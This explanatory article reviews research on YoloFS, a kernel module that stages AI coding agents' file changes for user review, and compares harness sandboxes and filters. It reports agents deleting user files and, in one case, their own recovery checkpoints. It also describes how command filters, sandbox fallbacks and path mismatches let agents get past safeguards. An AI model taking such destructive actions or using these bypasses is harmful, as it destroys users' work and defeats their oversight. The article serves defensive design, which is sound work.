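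### Why the guardrails failed

In 77 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the policy on file tools did not extend to shell commands. A harness might block its Read tool from opening a file but still run a shell command that prints the same file. Agents often have to use the shell because many harnesses offer no file tool for renaming, moving or copying. Shell commands accounted for roughly two thirds of the damage.

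More than 50 reports describe filters that checked a command's text and missed its effect. Many programs can delete a file, and a pattern that matches one of them doesn't match the rest. Copilot's filter still has this problem at 5,600 lines of code. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub that found 69 to 98.6 percent of them fragile, depending on the kind of bypass.

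Text matching is safer where a missed match leaves a restriction in place. Claude Code users can choose commands to run outside the sandbox by listing patterns such as `docker compose *`. According to Anthropic, a script that calls Docker internally doesn't match this pattern and stays in the sandbox, so the worst result of the missed match is a failed command.

In 41 reports, the sandbox was missing, interfered with legitimate work, or failed to prevent the harm. Sandboxes blocked test suites and access to GPUs, and users responded by turning off all protection. In other cases the sandbox worked as designed, but the agent still deleted valuable files inside the project.

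### Running a command again without the sandbox

When a sandbox blocks a legitimate command, someone or something must decide whether to rerun it without the sandbox. Codex asks the user by default but can also let a reviewer agent answer. Cursor sends the command to its reviewing model and warns that the model can allow a call the user would have blocked.

Whether Claude Code asks before rerunning a command outside the sandbox depends on the user's settings. In manual mode it asks, but Anthropic explains that a rule allowing a command also approves rerunning it outside the sandbox. If Ann has allowed `npm run *` to avoid repeated prompts, the agent can rerun such a command there without asking her, though she may have meant only that the command was harmless inside the sandbox.

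Claude Code also runs commands unprotected if the sandbox can't start, such as when a package is missing. One setting makes it exit instead, and another turns off the reruns. On a Mac, Codex refuses to run a command if the system can't enforce the chosen policy. *Running Codex safely* shows a configuration OpenAI uses internally, which requires the sandbox and has the automatic reviewer handle approvals.

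These decisions have the same problem as filters, because the person or model deciding on the rerun usually has the command but not a list of the files it will change.

### How YoloFS holds changes back

YoloFS is a Linux kernel module with a command-line program. A hook in the harness passes each shell command to that program, which runs it in a mount namespace where YoloFS provides the whole file tree. The command opens, renames and deletes files as usual, while YoloFS leaves the real files alone and keeps the changes in three places:

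- a file store, which holds the contents of new and changed files under plain numbers;
- an override tree in memory, which records whether a changed path leads to a staged file, to an existing file on the real disk, or to nothing;
- a journal on disk, which lists every change to the tree in order.

Suppose Ann's `docs` directory contains `plan.txt` and `old.txt`, and the agent runs three commands:

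```
mv docs/plan.txt docs/roadmap.txt
rm docs/old.txt
echo "Approved" >> docs/roadmap.txt
```

| Command | Change to the override tree | Journal record | Files on the real disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mv` | `roadmap.txt` leads to the real `plan.txt`; `plan.txt` leads to nothing | rename `plan.txt` to `roadmap.txt` | `plan.txt`, `old.txt` |
| `rm` | `old.txt` leads to nothing | delete `old.txt` | `plan.txt`, `old.txt` |
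| `echo` | `roadmap.txt` leads to staged file 1 | stage `roadmap.txt` as file 1 | `plan.txt`, `old.txt` |

The rename copies no data. YoloFS copies the contents of `plan.txt` only at the third command, when the agent opens the file for writing. If the agent lists the directory, it finds only `roadmap.txt`. Ann's editor runs outside YoloFS, so it still opens the original two files.

Ann can now review the rename, the added line and the deletion. If she commits the changes, the program replays the journal on the real directory, and if she discards them, it clears the staged state. The agent can't commit anything itself, because the kernel module rejects commit requests from processes inside the YoloFS tree.

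Staging lengthens the gap between an agent's read and the final write, which may come hours later. If Ann has edited the real `plan.txt` in the meantime, replaying the journal could overwrite her new text with the agent's version. Like an edit tool, a staging system needs to check at the moment of commit that the original hasn't changed. The experiments with YoloFS started each task in a fresh directory that nobody else was editing, so they didn't test this case.

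### Snapshots that keep the abandoned work

After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot, which Zhong and colleagues call traveling.

A snapshot consists of a marker in the journal and a new generation number. Each staged file is labeled with the number of the generation that created it. When a command writes to a staged file from an older generation, YoloFS makes a new copy and keeps the old one. To travel to a snapshot, the program replays the journal records that led to it, rebuilds the override tree from them, and has the kernel install the tree.

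Restoring a ZFS snapshot discards every later change, including the evidence of what went wrong. Traveling adds a marker to the journal and removes nothing, so Ann can still inspect the changes the agent abandoned, and the agent can go back to them if its correction was the mistake.

### Asking about a file instead of a command

Staging can't undo a read, so YoloFS must allow or block each read before it happens. Each path has one of five policies. *Allow* permits everything, *read-only* blocks writes, *deny* blocks all access, *ask* prompts the user for each access, and *write-ask* prompts the user only for writes. A path without its own policy inherits one from the nearest directory above it that has one.

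Suppose the script behind `make` tries to open Ann's SSH key, and the policy for that file is *ask*. The kernel module suspends the script and sends Ann the path, the operation and the name of the program. She can refuse once, or refuse and save a rule for next time. If she doesn't answer, YoloFS refuses after a time limit. "May this program read your SSH key?" is much easier to answer than "May the agent run `make`?", because Ann doesn't have to read the build scripts first.

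The journal also records refusals and policy changes. If a build fails because YoloFS blocked a file, the agent can find the reason in the journal even if the build's error message is unhelpful.

### Tests with hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command also damaged files. Some of the commands were readable scripts, while others hid the damage behind several layers of scripts or in a compiled program. They ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. They also ran three other agents, and gave none of the agents a hint to look for damage.

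| Setup | Result in 11 tasks |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | agent undid the damage in 8; accepted it in 3, where it stayed staged |
| Claude Code | damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Copilot CLI | damage in 10, asked the user in 1 |
| Gemini CLI | damage in 9, failed to run the command in 2 |
| Codex | asked the user in all 11 |

Codex prompted the user because its sandbox had blocked the commands. The prompts showed the command but not the damage it would cause, so the researchers counted these cases as neither successes nor failures.

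With YoloFS, Claude noticed that a compiled code checker had deleted two files, found this unusual for such a tool, and went back to an earlier state. In the three tasks where it accepted the damage, the changes looked like part of the job. A deployment script copied the source code to a staging directory and then deleted the original. An installer replaced the project's settings and its `.env` file with production defaults. A repair tool for configuration files reset two of them, and Claude mistook the new values for fixes.

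The real files survived in all 11 tasks, and this result is convincing because it follows from the design and doesn't depend on the model. The 8 corrections are weaker evidence. The projects had between 10 and 41 lines of code, so two missing files stood out, whereas a real build may change thousands of files. The researchers also tested YoloFS with only one agent, and they never gave Claude Code a list of changed files without staging. Much of the benefit may come from that list, which a harness could add to its shell tool today. Nobody tested whether a person reviewing the other three cases would have rejected the changes.

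### Routine tasks and speed

The researchers also gave the agents 112 simple tasks, such as deleting or copying one file inside the project, outside it or through a symbolic link.

| Setup | Tasks completed | User interactions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of times Claude Code stopped for the user, but Codex did just as well with an ordinary sandbox and a fallback. The count also leaves out the review at the end, which is the main work YoloFS gives the user. The test program always answered "allow" and "don't ask again" where it could, so the figures measure how often the agents asked, not how good the answers were.

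YoloFS read and wrote a large file at speeds within 2 percent of those of ext4, the usual Linux file system. OverlayFS, Linux's standard overlay file system, was up to 23 percent slower, and BranchFS, another research system, was up to 93 percent slower. The test used a file that YoloFS had already staged, but the first write to an existing file usually requires copying the whole file, which could cause a noticeable delay for a database of many gigabytes.

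### Git, snapshots and overlays

Existing tools provide parts of what YoloFS does:

| Method | What it can restore | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's own Git commits | committed files | uncommitted work and ignored files |
| a separate Git repository kept by the harness | project files as they were at each step | ignored files and files outside the project |
| ZFS or Btrfs snapshots | everything on that file system | can't separate Ann's changes from the agent's |
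| an overlay file system | everything, by discarding the upper layer | no history of steps; renames can be slow |
| YoloFS | everything the agent's commands changed, step by step | experimental, Linux only |

*Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* describes OpenDev, a coding agent that logs the old contents of each file its file tools change. This log misses changes made by shell commands, so OpenDev also runs `git add .` in a separate repository after every step that modifies files. Running `git reset --hard` in Ann's project destroys her uncommitted work but leaves the saved copies intact, because the two repositories share no history. However, `git add .` skips files that Ann has told Git to ignore, such as `.env`.

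The saved copies also have to be out of the agent's reach. In one report that Zhong and colleagues studied, an agent deleted many files and then crashed, and the checkpoints needed for recovery were gone too.

An overlay keeps the original files untouched, as YoloFS does, but it reproduces the directory structure in its upper layer. Renaming a file therefore copies the whole file, and renaming a directory can require copying everything in it. An overlay also holds only the latest state, so an agent that notices a mistake five commands later has to discard all its work or repair the damage by hand.

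For a project in Git, a virtual machine with its own clone is probably the most practical form of staging now available. Docker offers this as clone mode, which mounts Ann's repository read-only in the virtual machine and has the agent work on a private copy. Ann can review the agent's commits with the Git tools she already uses. She gets less detail about individual commands than YoloFS would give her, but the virtual machine isolates the whole agent.

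### What the file system can't decide

Zhong and colleagues argue that control belongs in the file system because that is where a command's effects occur. Their case is strong for changes to local files. The same rule applies whether the agent uses `rm`, a Python script or a build tool. The kernel also resolves the path before it applies the rule, which avoids the mismatched names that let agents past the checks in Cursor and the MCP file server. But the argument holds only for processes that run inside YoloFS. A hook for shell commands doesn't cover a harness's own file tools. To cover those, the user has to run the whole agent inside YoloFS.

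Secrets need a further control. Ann's build may have a good reason to read `.env`, but once she allows that, the file system can't control where the contents go. In its documentation, Anthropic calls for network isolation as well, because a misled agent could otherwise send out whatever it can read. According to OpenAI, network access in Codex's permission profiles is off unless the user turns it on.

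Other effects never pass through local files. If the agent changes a shared database and Ann then discards its staged files, the database keeps the change, and her code may no longer match it. Staging can't undo a sent email or a published package either.

The file system also has no information about what Ann wanted, so it treats a wrong formula that replaces a correct one as an ordinary write. She has to catch the error in review, and review can become as automatic as clicking through prompts. In one of the 290 reports, a user repeatedly approved the deletion of configuration files without reading the requests. A single review at the end of a session interrupts less than hundreds of prompts, but a list of 400 changed files can lead to the same habit. Listing deletions, changes to ignored files and changes outside the project first would help, since Git can't restore most of these.

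A reviewing model, like the one in Cursor, can compare a change with Ann's request, which the file system can't do. Today these models mostly judge a command before it runs, so they have to predict its effects. With staging, the model could examine the actual changes, and Ann could still reverse its mistakes until she commits.
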